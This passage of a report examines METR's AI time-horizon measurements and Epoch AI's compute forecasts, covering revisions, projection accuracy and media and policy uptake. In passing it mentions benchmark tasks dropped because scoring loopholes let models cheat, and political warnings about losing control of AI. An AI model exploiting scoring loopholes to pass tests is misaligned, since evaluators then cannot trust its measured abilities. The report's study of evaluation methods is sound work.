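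Evaluators could test METR's explanation by running successive OpenAI models on the same benchmarks twice, once with a small, fixed limit on output tokens and once with a generous one. If METR is right, scores under the small limit should start rising faster in early 2026, and the extra gain from more tokens should grow more slowly than before. Existing ECI data can't show whether METR is right, because the last non-reasoning model to set a record was GPT-4.5, in February 2025.

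More loss data, which only OpenAI can supply, would help distinguish METR's account from gw's. Loss measured on text other than OpenAI's code would show whether the break is general. If OpenAI was only catching up, its loss should soon return to a slower decline.

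## How published trends were revised and how projections turned out

METR has published two time horizons for GPT-5, 2 hours 17 minutes and 3 hours 34 minutes, because it measured the model on two versions of its task suite. Neither figure is a mistake. Other figures changed because METR found an error in its calculations, and some projections turned out wrong even though the measurements behind them were sound. Readers often confuse these cases. They assume METR is admitting an error when it changes its task suite, or that the data were bad when a projection turns out wrong.

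### What the new tasks changed

METR released its larger suite on January 29, 2026, expanding it from 170 tasks to 228. It added 73 tasks, removed 15, and changed the description, the human time or both for another 53, leaving 102 of the original tasks unchanged. Most of the removed and changed tasks had confusing instructions, faulty scoring programs or loopholes that made cheating easy.

METR then reran 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. It skipped the others because they were no longer available, needed a very different scaffold, or had been far behind the leading models when they came out.

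| Model | Original suite | Larger suite | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 min | 3.5 min | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 min | 3.6 min | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 min | 60 min | +7% |
| GPT-5 | 138 min | 214 min | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 min | 320 min | +11% |

Older models had shorter time horizons on the larger suite than on the original, and newer models had longer ones. GPT-5's time horizon was 26 times that of the first GPT-4 on the original suite and 61 times on the larger one. The models came out 29 months apart, so these ratios imply a doubling every 6.2 months on the original suite and every 4.9 months on the larger one.

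The new tasks therefore changed the recent trend but not the long-run one:

| Models included | Doubling time, original suite | Doubling time, larger suite |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

METR did not rerun GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, so it used their old values in both long-run fits. Keeping these early points fixed limited how much the trend line could change, though it now fits the data slightly worse. The middle row matters more, because a doubling time of 165 days means growth of about 4.6 times a year, while 131 days means about 6.9 times.

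METR pointed out that the new estimate of 131 days lies within the original estimate's confidence interval of 129 to 211 days, but acknowledged that this is only limited reassurance. The interval shows how much the result might vary with an entirely new set of tasks. The two suites share most of their tasks, yet changing the rest moved the estimate almost to the bottom of the interval.

METR's explanation for the change is that the added tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, because it had no strict rule for choosing them. It had also moved its tests from its own software, Vivaria, to Inspect, which UK AISI developed. GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly lower on the original tasks in Inspect, but METR attributes only a small part of the overall change to the software. It considers the larger suite an improvement, which is reasonable. That doesn't make the 165-day estimate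 an error, because METR measured something slightly different the second time.

### An error in the curve fitting

On March 3, 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting program. The program was supposed to choose each model's horizon h and slope β to fit the results as closely as possible, but it also applied a penalty proportional to β². The penalty favored small values of β, so every curve came out slightly too shallow. Statisticians sometimes add such penalties deliberately to keep a fit from going to extremes when data are thin, but METR concluded that pulling the slope toward zero had no good justification here.

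For a strong model, a shallower curve pushes the 50% horizon up. If a model succeeds on 80% of two-hour tasks, METR's formula gives a 50% horizon of 11.3 hours when β is 0.8 and 14.5 hours when β is 0.7. For a weak model, most of the evidence is failures on longer tasks, and a shallower curve pushes the horizon down. The mistake therefore made the trend look steeper than it was.

The correction lowered recent models' horizons at 50% success by up to 20% and changed earlier models' horizons less. Horizons at 80% success generally rose. METR first listed Claude Opus 4.6 on its chart on February 20 at 14 hours 30 minutes. The corrected figure, which people now quote, is about 12 hours.

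A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling. On the larger suite, the horizon doubled about six and a half times between the first GPT-4 and Opus 4.5, so the mistake can't have changed the growth rate by much more than 5%. The change of tasks in January affected the trend much more, though it involved no error.

### Scoring the seven-month trend

In a 2025 paper, METR estimated that time horizons were doubling about every seven months and warned that growth might have sped up in 2024, perhaps to one doubling every three to five months. The table projects both rates from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time horizon of 56 minutes in February 2025, using four months for the faster rate.

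| Date and model | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025, GPT-5 | 1.6 hours | 2.4 hours | 2.3 hours |
| November 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.3 hours | 4.4 hours | 4.8 hours |
| February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.1 hours | 7.5 hours | 12 hours |
| November 2026, GPT-6 Astra | 7.5 hours | 36 hours | about 40 hours |

The seven-month projection was too low every time, by a factor of about four after one year. Measurement error can't explain the gap, because even the lowest of METR's alternative estimates for Opus 4.6, 5 hours 9 minutes, is well above the projected three hours and would imply a doubling every 4.9 months.

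The four-month projection was much more accurate, and GPT-5's result matched it almost exactly. Opus 4.6's result was 1.6 times the projected value, a difference within that model's wide confidence interval.

The last row is the least certain. Faisal (2026), citing The Information, reported in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models could finish tasks that take a person about a work week. That figure is rounded, and Kinniment and colleagues used new tasks to measure it. It is well below the roughly 70 hours that a 3.6-month doubling time implies for November, possibly because the new tasks give shorter horizons or because the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 was too high.

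In its January announcement, METR described growth during 2025 as consistent with historical trends. It also reported a doubling time of 109 days for models since 2024, measured on the original suite, compared with 196 days for the whole period, so the long-run average was already a poor predictor of the next model's performance.

Forecasters who worked directly with METR's data also missed. On January 14, 2026, Cotra forecast a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 60% chance that it would fall between 15 and 40 hours. The long-run trend implied slightly less than 20 hours, but she went higher in case growth had sped up. Seven weeks later, after the Opus 4.6 result, she called the forecast much too conservative and guessed more than 100 hours. If METR's November result is correctly read as a work week, her January forecast was too low and her March guess, with a few weeks of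 the year left, looks too high.

METR itself relied on such projections in its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, where it extended capability trends to set an upper limit on the risk from models that OpenAI might build next. If the assumed trend is too slow, the limit will be too low, so evaluators assessing safety have reason to prefer the faster of two plausible rates, which in this case was also the more accurate.

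### Epoch AI on the longest training run

Epoch AI's nine-month limit on training runs comes from weighing more training time against better chips. If computing per dollar grows at a continuous rate g, and the developer trains for the last L years before a deadline T, the total computing per dollar is proportional to

L × e<sup>g(T − L)</sup>

A longer run gives more time, but on older chips. The total is greatest when L = 1/g.

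Epoch AI's *The Longest Training Run* estimated the longest sensible training run, and the result depended heavily on what the growth rate g included. With improvements in chips alone, g was 0.281 a year and the limit was 3.55 years. Training budgets were also growing, which gave developers another reason to wait. Including that growth raised g to 1.31 a year and cut the limit to about nine months.

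Epoch AI's current version of the analysis changes the limit only slightly, to 8.6 months, but the reasoning behind it has changed more. Epoch AI no longer counts growing budgets, because it now thinks a developer can add newly bought chips to a run already under way. Instead, it counts better training methods, which cut the compute needed for a given result threefold each year. With chips improving 1.35-fold a year, g is ln 3 + ln 1.35, or about 1.40, and 1/g is 8.6 months. The old and new limits are close because budgets happen to grow about as fast as training methods improve.

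In *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*, Epoch AI assumed that training runs would get no longer than one year. It also tried a limit of three years, which would delay the slowdown to 2031. The projected date therefore depends mostly on the assumed limit.

Epoch AI's central date for reaching the limit is May 2027, so it is too early to judge this projection. If training times grow 1.4-fold a year and reach 8.6 months in May 2027, the largest runs of late 2026 should already take about seven months, which someone could check now. But developers rarely publish training times, so the projection could fail without anyone outside the companies noticing.

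### Epoch AI on compute and transformative AI

Epoch AI's 2024 estimate that training compute grows four- to fivefold a year is easier to check. Applied to Epoch AI's figure of 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP for GPT-4 in March 2023, that rate gives a largest training run of 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> to 8 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP by July 2025. Grok 4, released that month, used about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, at the bottom of the range. The GPT-4 figure is one of Epoch AI's most uncertain estimates, so the close match is partly luck.

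The record has not been broken since, as far as anyone outside the companies knows. Growth at the same rate until November 2026 would give 3 × 10<sup>27</sup> to 7 × 10<sup>27</sup>, at least six times the figure for Grok 4. Epoch AI has nonetheless raised its growth estimate to fivefold a year, partly because it changed which models it counts.

Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the total computing power of Google's TPU chips shipped by Broadcom doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents, so a shortage of chips doesn't explain the missing record. Companies may have used the extra chips for other purposes or kept larger runs secret.

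The same secrecy will also make it hard to check Epoch AI's projection of between about 10 and 80 notable models above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP by 2027, depending on the scenario.

In 2023 Epoch AI built a model to project the arrival of transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world as much as the industrial revolution did. The model started from how much text a human judge would need to read to tell an AI's scientific writing from an expert's. It used a scaling law to convert that amount into the compute needed to train an AI whose writing could pass as an expert's, and treated the result as an upper limit on the compute required. It then projected spending, chip prices and training methods to find when available compute would exceed the requirement. The model gives a median arrival year of 2029 and a 57% chance by 2030. Epoch AI described these figures as a well-informed extrapolation,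 not its overall view.

Several revisions changed these odds without any new evidence about AI. In August 2023 Epoch AI fixed a bug that had produced extremely low compute requirements in a small share of simulations. In January 2024 it stopped assuming that transformative AI would arrive this century. Under the old assumption, the current 57% probability of transformative AI by 2030 would be 63%.

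In October 2023 Epoch AI raised its projected growth in spending on large training runs from 34–91% a year, based on the very largest runs, to 146–246% (about 2.5 to 3.5 times a year), based on all significant runs. It now estimates that the cost of training the largest models grows 3.5 times a year, which is at the top of the revised range and far above the original one. The main projection is still unresolved, although the model gave a 10% chance that the projected outcome would happen by 2025, which has passed.

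### *AI 2027* and the time-horizon chart

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the best-known forecast to use METR's data, describes a scenario of rapid progress toward superhuman AI. It came out two weeks after METR's first chart. To estimate when AI could take over programming, the forecasters extrapolated METR's 80% horizon until it reached a level they judged sufficient. They also allowed for superexponential growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the one before.

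Forecasts of superexponential growth are very sensitive to how quickly the doubling time shrinks. If the next doubling takes four months and each one after that takes 10% less time, the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months. If each takes 5% less, that happens after 80 months. These curves are hard to tell apart with a few years of data.

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who helped write the AI 2027 scenario, reported in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted speed. They raised the estimate to 75% in July after more data came in. Scores on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified reached 74.5% by mid-2025, against a forecast of 85%. OpenAI's yearly revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.

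They gave their time horizon forecast two grades. METR's 80% horizon had grown at 1.04 times the speed of a central path from their April 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the speed of the curve they had shown readers in a graph that contained an error. The higher grade is a fair test of their model, but most readers saw only the curve, so the lower grade better describes the forecast the public received.

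METR's January re-measurement then moved the group's forecasts earlier. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) switched to the larger suite and added newly measured models. They cut their assumed doubling time from 5.5 months to four for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland, partly because the larger suite showed a faster trend. They forecast when an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

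Going from an 80% horizon of just over one hour to a year of work, or 2,000 hours, takes about 11 doublings. That is about five years at 5.5 months per doubling, or three years and eight months at four. The measured data can't establish what horizon is sufficient, and Kokotajlo also lowered his own threshold from three years of work to one, which shortens the projection by another six months at four months per doubling.

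By August the group no longer wanted to rely on the time horizon alone. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote that nobody knew what horizon would correspond to full automation of coding, or whether any finite one would. They added methods based on how much AI speeds up programmers and on AI companies' revenue.

In November their forecasts moved again, mostly because of METR's report on Anthropic, which relied on access-based testing rather than the public chart. METR had estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold, a level it reached five months sooner than *AI 2027* had projected. Less than three months earlier, even their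 fastest forecast had put the chance of this below 4%. All of them now expected AI to surpass the best human AI researchers during 2027.

Tadepalli had earlier endorsed METR's findings on Anthropic, but in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026) he thinks the forecasters moved too quickly. The report bears on whether AI can automate AI research, but it has no evidence on whether automated research would soon produce AI better than experts at everything else. That might require slowly collecting data in other fields. Tadepalli also suspects that much of the acceleration came from more computing power for experiments.

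Naam graded the scenario against company data and reached the opposite conclusion from the scenario's writers, who had graded it themselves. At 80% success, the horizons in *AI 2027* were 111 times as long as the one Naam calculated for real work at OpenAI and 114 times as long as the one for Google. Those ratios are about three times the ones Naam found for projections based on Epoch AI's index, so much of the excess comes from the scenario and not from benchmarks in general. Both grades can be right, because the scenario's writers assessed the growth of METR's benchmark, while Naam assessed what a horizon means for everyday research.

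Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026), who also used METR's data, were more cautious. In *The Customer Is the Builder*, they found a doubling time of 129 days since 2023 and used it to ask when companies might write their own software instead of buying it. They called the result an extrapolation, not a forecast of what customers would do.

### Which way the errors ran

A curve-fitting mistake led METR to overstate the time horizons of the newest models it had measured, and most of its later robustness checks also lowered those estimates. But the time horizons of later models grew faster than METR's published trend, which had them doubling every seven months. Even if each of METR's measurements were cut by a third, that trend would still have been too slow.

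Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that most were too low, including Todd's own extrapolation of the trend. People with strong records of forecasting world events were furthest off, while AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd's finding fits the record of METR's chart but not that of *AI 2027*, which overestimated progress in 2025.

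At least one careful forecaster drew the wrong conclusion from GPT-5. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) moved the expected automation of AI research later because progress in 2025 had not been unusually fast. But GPT-5 was already on the four-month line, and Opus 4.6 passed it six months later. The post also warned that METR's suite might not measure horizons beyond about eight hours, which proved close to correct.

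### How openly the evaluators revised their work

METR announced both of its 2026 revisions. When it changed the tasks, it published the old and new estimates side by side, with the data for both, and its chart still lets readers switch between the two series. When it corrected the error, it added a line to the chart's change log on March 3 that mentioned a regularization mistake but not its size. The full explanation came 17 days later. Until then, readers who had quoted 14.5 hours for Opus 4.6 could learn from the log that the figure had changed, but had to check the chart again to see by how much.

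In May 2026, the notes below METR's chart still gave the old estimate of GPT-5's time horizon, about 2 hours and 17 minutes, more than three months after METR had re-measured it.

Epoch AI kept a more detailed log for its model of transformative AI, with nine dated entries between July 2023 and March 2024 that recorded even reworded sentences. It gave reasons for most substantive changes, and also gave the old values for the two ranges it revised in October 2023. However, the technical appendix still lists spending growth centered on 62.7% a year, which matches the range Epoch AI had abandoned, and a rate of progress in training methods from an even earlier version. Anyone rebuilding the model from the appendix would get the assumptions of mid-2023, not those behind the published median of 2029.

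## How the findings reached the press, the public and lawmakers

Most people who know METR's numbers learned them from a newspaper, a social media post or a speech, and few will ever see METR's change log. A finding can spread widely this way and have little effect. A journalist may mention it, an official body may include it in a document that governments rely on, or someone with power may act differently because of it. Mentions are easy to find, and official uses are rarer. Changed decisions are the hardest to show, because a decision usually has several causes and the people who make it seldom say which one mattered.

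### How the chart became famous

METR published its time-horizon chart in March 2025. That October, Stephen Witt called METR "the world's informal A.I. umpire" in the New York Times, as Nguyen and Fithian note. In April 2026, Times columnist Kevin Roose compared the chart to Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a computer chip doubles at a steady pace. His column, *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026), reprinted in The Star, described METR as an obscure nonprofit of 30 people whose chart had become an obsession for AI researchers and Wall Street investors. Roose thought it might be only a slight exaggeration to say the chart was holding up the global stock market.

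The AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt has compared METR's graph to the Keeling Curve, the record of rising carbon dioxide in the atmosphere, and suggested that it could guide strategy on AI risk as the Keeling Curve did on climate. Nguyen and Fithian point out that Moore's law and the Keeling Curve track physical quantities, while the vertical axis of METR's graph shows a statistical estimate that others can dispute and improve.

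Roose also wrote that companies had spent hundreds of billions of dollars on chips and data centers in hopes of keeping the chart's line rising. Investors may well cite the chart, but companies were already building up computing power before METR drew it. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for leading language models had been growing fivefold a year since 2020, five years before the chart.

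Reporters often present the chart alongside its makers' personal views. According to Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure*, one METR researcher told old college friends that the future would be "totally insane and chaotic", then posted the message on social media. Roose asked METR's researchers how likely it was that an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems build ever better successors, would start in 2026, and got answers from under 1% to around 10%. These are informed guesses, and the chart itself contains no such probabilities. A reader who sees both in one article could still easily take them for a single finding.

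Nathan Witkin, writing in Transformer, saw the chart's popularity as a warning that flawed research can win over even experts if it lends rigor to a story they already believe. Popularity is not evidence of quality, but several critics have since refitted METR's data and still found exponential growth, so the chart did not spread on presentation alone.

### What readers took the chart to mean

MIT Technology Review called the time-horizon graph "the most misunderstood graph in AI". Roose quoted that description, but his own column contains two of the common misreadings. One comes where the column introduces the measure by saying that people want to know how long AI agents "could work before getting stuck". A time horizon measures human working time, not the AI's. Thomas Kwa of METR had put this error at the top of a list of misunderstandings three months before the column.

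The column also described the horizon as the length of task that an agent could complete "reliably", but METR's headline figure is the length at which an agent succeeds half the time. *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, in Gary Marcus's newsletter, argues that a system that succeeds on half of its 16-hour tasks is extremely useful to a researcher who checks everything and keeps only what works, but a disaster for a company that sends the output straight to customers, because such uses need success rates between 95% and 99.9%. By METR's logistic formula with a slope of 1, a model with a 16-hour horizon reaches 95% only on tasks of about 50 minutes or less, and 99.9% on tasks of about one minute. METR does not trust its formula at such extremes, but the rough sizes show that a 50% horizon is a poor guide to how well a model works unsupervised.

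The broadest misreading of the chart was to apply a result about software tasks to tasks in general. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *The latest AI scaling graph*, complained that social media posts had done this and that none of them considered that the result might not carry over. METR (2025) agreed, writing in a post about how it communicates that many people took it to be making claims about all tasks and that it wished its blog post had been clearer about the limits. Kwa later gave the counterexample of making coffee in the real world, for which Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about two minutes at a time when METR measured the leading models' software horizons in hours.

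The growth rate also changed as the findings were retold. Newsroom America, summarizing MIT Technology Review's coverage, reported that the original chart showed a doubling every four months. The 2025 paper's headline figure was seven months, though four is closer to the pace of recent models.

Some writers tried to correct misreadings of METR's chart. After Sydney Von Arx, a METR staff member, told MIT Technology Review that people were "reading too much into the graph", the journalist Derek Thompson interviewed METR employees and compiled a list of myths about it. In *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, Philip Fox advised policymakers to watch the slope of the curve and not to worry about whether a model's true horizon is 12 hours or 16. This advice is sound for the long-run trend but less reliable for the last few years, because the slope for that period shifted when METR changed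 its tasks in January 2026.

It is unclear how much METR's corrections helped. Roose spent an afternoon at METR's office, talked to its research leaders, and still described the time horizon in terms that Kwa's note had rejected. By November 2026, MIT Technology Review was at least distinguishing between tasks a program can grade and tasks that need judgment. It also quoted the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor, who welcomed METR's move toward more creative evaluations but said much more work was needed, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports AI Models Lag on Judgment-Heavy Tasks* (2026).

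### The slowdown and the supposed 18% gain

METR's 2025 trial found that experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI. In its post on communication, METR described how staff argued over the title of the main figure, which they thought would circulate on its own. One option was "Developers Overestimate Speedup". The evidence for overestimation was stronger than the evidence for a slowdown, whose confidence interval ran almost down to zero. Staff also expected the overestimation to hold in more settings, and suspected that the slowdown might not apply to other ways of working or to later models.

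METR put the slowdown in the title because it was a real measured effect and was in tension with METR's own time-horizon results. Many METR researchers believed that AI was advancing fast, so if they were wrong, playing down the slowdown would have misled people toward their own views. METR also added context to the title and subtitle, including the developers' experience, the size of their projects and the numbers of people and tasks.

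The slowdown figure from METR's study of AI coding circulated without its context. Roose recalled that skeptics took the study as proof that AI coding was mostly hype. Birchtree's *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower* describes the result as having been "all over the place", and the blogger came across METR's February 2026 update only long after it appeared. One blogger's experience is weak evidence, but surprising results in other fields also tend to get more attention than their revisions.

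After the update, some people made the opposite error. Bowley, in *METR's developer productivity research*, reported that posts were claiming METR had now found an 18% productivity boost, and replied, "That's not what the article says." The 18% figure in the update is METR's estimate for the ten developers who returned from the first trial. Its interval included a slowdown, and METR (2026) called the data "only very weak evidence" of how much faster developers had become.

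METR's wording may have contributed to how Roose's column reported the result. The update gives it as "a speedup of -18%", which taken literally is a slowdown. A reader who works out the intended meaning is left with a simple figure for a speedup. The column said METR had estimated a speedup of about 20%. That might be 18% rounded, or a conversion, since doing a job in 82% of the time means working 1.22 times as fast. Either way, METR had declined to endorse the number that the column presented as METR's conclusion. Roose was right about the direction, because METR did think that developers were probably faster by early 2026.

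Bowley also objected that both numbers come from single tasks done by independent contributors to open-source projects, not by teams shipping products. He cited a report in which CircleCI, a company that sells software-testing services, found that programmers were writing code faster, but less of it was reaching users and systems were becoming less stable.

### Use in official documents

The *International AI Safety Report* is the most prominent official document to use the time-horizon trend. More than 100 experts wrote it, and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award, chairs it. More than 30 countries and international organizations nominated members of its advisory panel, and its 2026 edition appeared on February 3, in time to inform a summit in India that month, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026).

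According to the Irish Examiner's *Seven takeaways from the latest artificial intelligence safety report*, the report cites METR's 2025 finding that the length of certain software engineering tasks AI can do doubles every seven months, and projects that AI could complete tasks of several hours by 2027 if the pace holds. The newspaper specifies software tasks, a detail most popular accounts omitted, but it doesn't give the success rate, on which the projection depends. At a 50% success rate, Claude Opus 4.5 had already reached almost five hours in November 2025, before the report came out. At 80%, the leading model could do tasks of only a little over an hour, which a seven-month doubling time would extend to about three hours by early 2027. The projection makes more sense if the experts had the 80% figure in mind.

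A citation in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts METR's number in front of governments. The report is meant to give decision-makers evidence and makes no policy recommendations, as Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* explains.

The British government's AI Security Institute cites METR and also makes its own measurements. It has tested models since November 2023, and the first edition of its *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that performance in some areas was doubling every eight months. AI models could do apprentice-level cybersecurity tasks half the time, up from just over 10% in early 2024. A later edition estimates time horizons and notes that its latest doubling times are close to METR's. For the period before Anthropic's Claude Mythos, the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months whichever single model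 was left out of the calculation.

The institute's agreement with METR is useful evidence, since the institute could have contradicted METR. It is not fully independent, though, because both organizations test many of the same models on similar tasks. The institute also has only a few measurements of how long humans take on its longest tasks.

Epoch AI counted 107 notable mentions in media and reports during 2025, twice as many as the year before. Among the reports that used its data were the International Energy Agency's *Energy and AI* and a Federal Reserve note on AI competition in advanced economies. Notes in that Federal Reserve series give the views of staff economists, so a citation there shows that economists at the central bank find the data useful, but not that the bank has based any policy on it.

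In the same year, Epoch AI briefed members of Congress at an Aspen Institute conference, spoke to congressional staff and to the British government's AI directorate, and took paid consulting work from UK AISI and the EU AI Office. It has published no account of what it advised or what the officials did afterward. The clearest link from its data to policymakers is in Germany, though it extends only to conversations. Fox, who works at the KIRA Center, told the organization that a report on Germany's AI computing strategy relied heavily on Epoch AI's database of computing clusters and that the report informed conversations with senior policymakers.

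### Epoch AI's count of models above legal thresholds

Some laws use training compute to decide which AI models need extra oversight. Compute is a crude measure of what a model can do, but a developer knows it before anyone has tested the model. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP poses "systemic risks", and requires its developer to evaluate it, reduce those risks and report serious incidents. In the United States, President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report training runs above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California adopted the same threshold that year to define a frontier model, and placed its strictest requirements on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

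Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP to train GPT-4, about twice the European threshold and a fifth of the American one. The first model in Epoch AI's data to cross the American threshold was xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected how many more models would cross such thresholds. It estimates the largest training run of each future year from expected spending, the price of computing and the length of the run. It then assumes that other models will be distributed below the largest one much as they were between 2010 and 2024, adjusted for how many developers stay near the frontier. Finally, it draws the projected number of new models from that distribution and counts those above the threshold.

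| Scenario | Cost of the largest cluster in 2030 | Notable models released in 2030 | Models near the largest run in 2030 | Models above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | $30 billion | 68 | 3 | 61 |
| Median | $200 billion | 162 | 11 | 235 |
| Aggressive | $1 trillion | 310 | 56 | 528 |

The median scenario has about 30 such models at the start of 2027 and 235 three years later, so the number roughly doubles every year. Epoch AI concluded that regulators would have to either handle many models or raise the thresholds over time. To keep pace with the largest runs, which grow 4.6-fold a year in this scenario, a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> in 2027 would have to reach about 10<sup>28</sup> by 2030.

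The inputs involve considerable judgment. Epoch AI asked 13 of its staff for forecasts and chose scenarios that roughly matched them. It also cut the spending figures after finding that the first versions implied unreasonable power demand in 2030.

The legal count could be higher or lower than Epoch AI's. Epoch AI treats DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as one model because the company made R1 by training V3 further, while a law might count them separately. Epoch AI also leaves out models that aren't notable, which matters more at lower thresholds. In May 2025 at least 324 models were probably above 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, and Epoch AI considered only 156 of them notable. Because one company often makes several large models, a law such as California's, which puts duties on developers, would cover far fewer companies than models.

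Epoch AI's projection informed the debate about these thresholds but cannot have set them, because the executive order and the AI Act both came before it. Officials may have used its older estimates of training compute, which were already public when the thresholds were chosen, but only the drafting records could confirm this. The consulting work for the EU AI Office came after the act had fixed its threshold. The European Commission can change that threshold, and a revision that followed Epoch AI's argument would be much better evidence that the research had shaped a rule.

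### The campaign for a slowdown

Nguyen and Fithian write that METR's chart helped prompt calls to slow AI development, including from Bengio and Senator Bernie Sanders, before the idea became front-page news in the United States in summer 2026. Sanders is on record using METR's result, but it is much less clear that the result led either of them to act.

On February 25, 2026, Sanders told the Senate that, according to METR, the length of tasks AI can complete was "doubling roughly every 7 months" (Congressional Record, 2026). He did not say that the tasks were in software or that the AI completed them only half the time. These omissions matter because he went on to talk about truck drivers, accountants and fast-food workers. METR has found that the tasks AI can complete are far shorter outside programming, and it has no such measurement for truck driving.

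He also understated the recent pace. A month earlier, METR had published a doubling time of 131 days, a little over four months, for models since 2023. The seven-month figure was still about right for the whole period since 2019.

Sanders gave METR's finding one sentence of a long speech. He moved on to the $670 billion that four companies were spending on data centers that year, then to job losses, children's mental health, electricity use and the danger of losing control of AI. He said, without naming a source, that training the most advanced models would soon take an octillion (10<sup>27</sup>) calculations. That is about twice Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. He ended by promising a bill to ban new AI data centers until the country had time to decide how to make AI safe.

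Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez later proposed that bill. Its text opens with warnings from AI company executives and from Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of neural networks, followed by a 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause and a 2025 statement on superintelligence. These are the opinions of prominent people, which the sponsors evidently thought would persuade more than a measurement. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Sanders's Senate office, also cites more than 100 local communities that had enacted moratoriums on data centers. Those communities had their own reasons, such as electricity prices, that were unrelated to how long a task AI can do.

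Sanders's later appeals drew on other material. In August 2026 he wrote to AI companies asking for a pause. The letter, as published by his Senate office, quotes the companies' own promises, including Anthropic's 2023 commitment to stop scaling if its safety procedures fell behind. In September he and Representative Greg Casar proposed to ban superintelligent AI permanently and to pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator had set safety rules. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, Sanders's office introduced the plan with frightening news stories about the companies.

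In the Senate on December 1, Bernie Sanders called AI a national emergency. He spoke of "a pace once thought unimaginable" and said that voters had sent an unmistakable message by passing 46 of 47 measures to restrict data centers (Giella, 2026, *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*). The declaration had no legal force, since only the president can declare a national emergency, but Sanders will have a Senate majority behind him when he tries again in January (Gioino, 2026, *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*).

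The idea that AI is speeding up recurs throughout, and METR supplied the best-known number for it. But Sanders had many other grounds, and he could plausibly have given the February speech without METR's sentence.

The case that METR's chart prompted Bengio's advocacy is weaker. He signed the 2023 open letter two years before the chart existed. The safety report he chairs extends the time-horizon trend into the future but makes no recommendations. The chart may have given him a better argument for a view he already held.

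### Who changed their minds

The evidence that these findings change beliefs comes from people who wrote down what they had thought, what they read and what they thought afterward. AI forecasters do this more than anyone else. In August 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research moved his forecast for automated AI research later. METR's data showed time horizons doubling every 135 days that year, and he had thought even faster progress was possible. Cotra moved her forecast earlier after METR's result for Claude Opus 4.6. Both named the measurement that changed their forecasts, which makes these cases much clearer than anything in the public debate.

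Both forecasters, however, already followed METR closely and knew enough about the confidence intervals to discount the headline number. Their reactions are therefore weak evidence of how a newspaper reader responds to a steep line on a graph.

Most statements that this research informed decisions come from Epoch AI's survey of its own audience, from which it published selected favorable replies. Luke Muehlhauser, who directs AI policy grants at Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder, told Epoch AI that its reports often supplied numbers for the analysis of AI timelines behind Coefficient Giving's grants. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind said the company used Epoch AI's method for combining benchmarks to understand its internal models, and that this supports a wide variety of decisions. Of the replies, Shah's comes closest to describing a changed decision, but Google DeepMind had commissioned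 the work and he was one of its co-authors.

Roose wrote that chief executives had made radical changes in strategy because AI might eventually replace entire departments. He named no company, and executives could have developed that fear from almost any news about AI.

Giella cites a Politico poll in which about two thirds of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity, but the poll doesn't show whether that worry came from a chart, a film or a nearby data center. An experiment could better isolate the effect of METR's chart. Researchers could show one random group a newspaper's account of the chart, a second group the same chart with Kwa's corrections, and a third group neither, then ask all three how soon AI will be able to do a month of skilled work. Comparing their answers would show how much the chart changes people's expectations and whether the corrections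 make any difference to those who read them.

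## What standing the research brings and what still depends on developers

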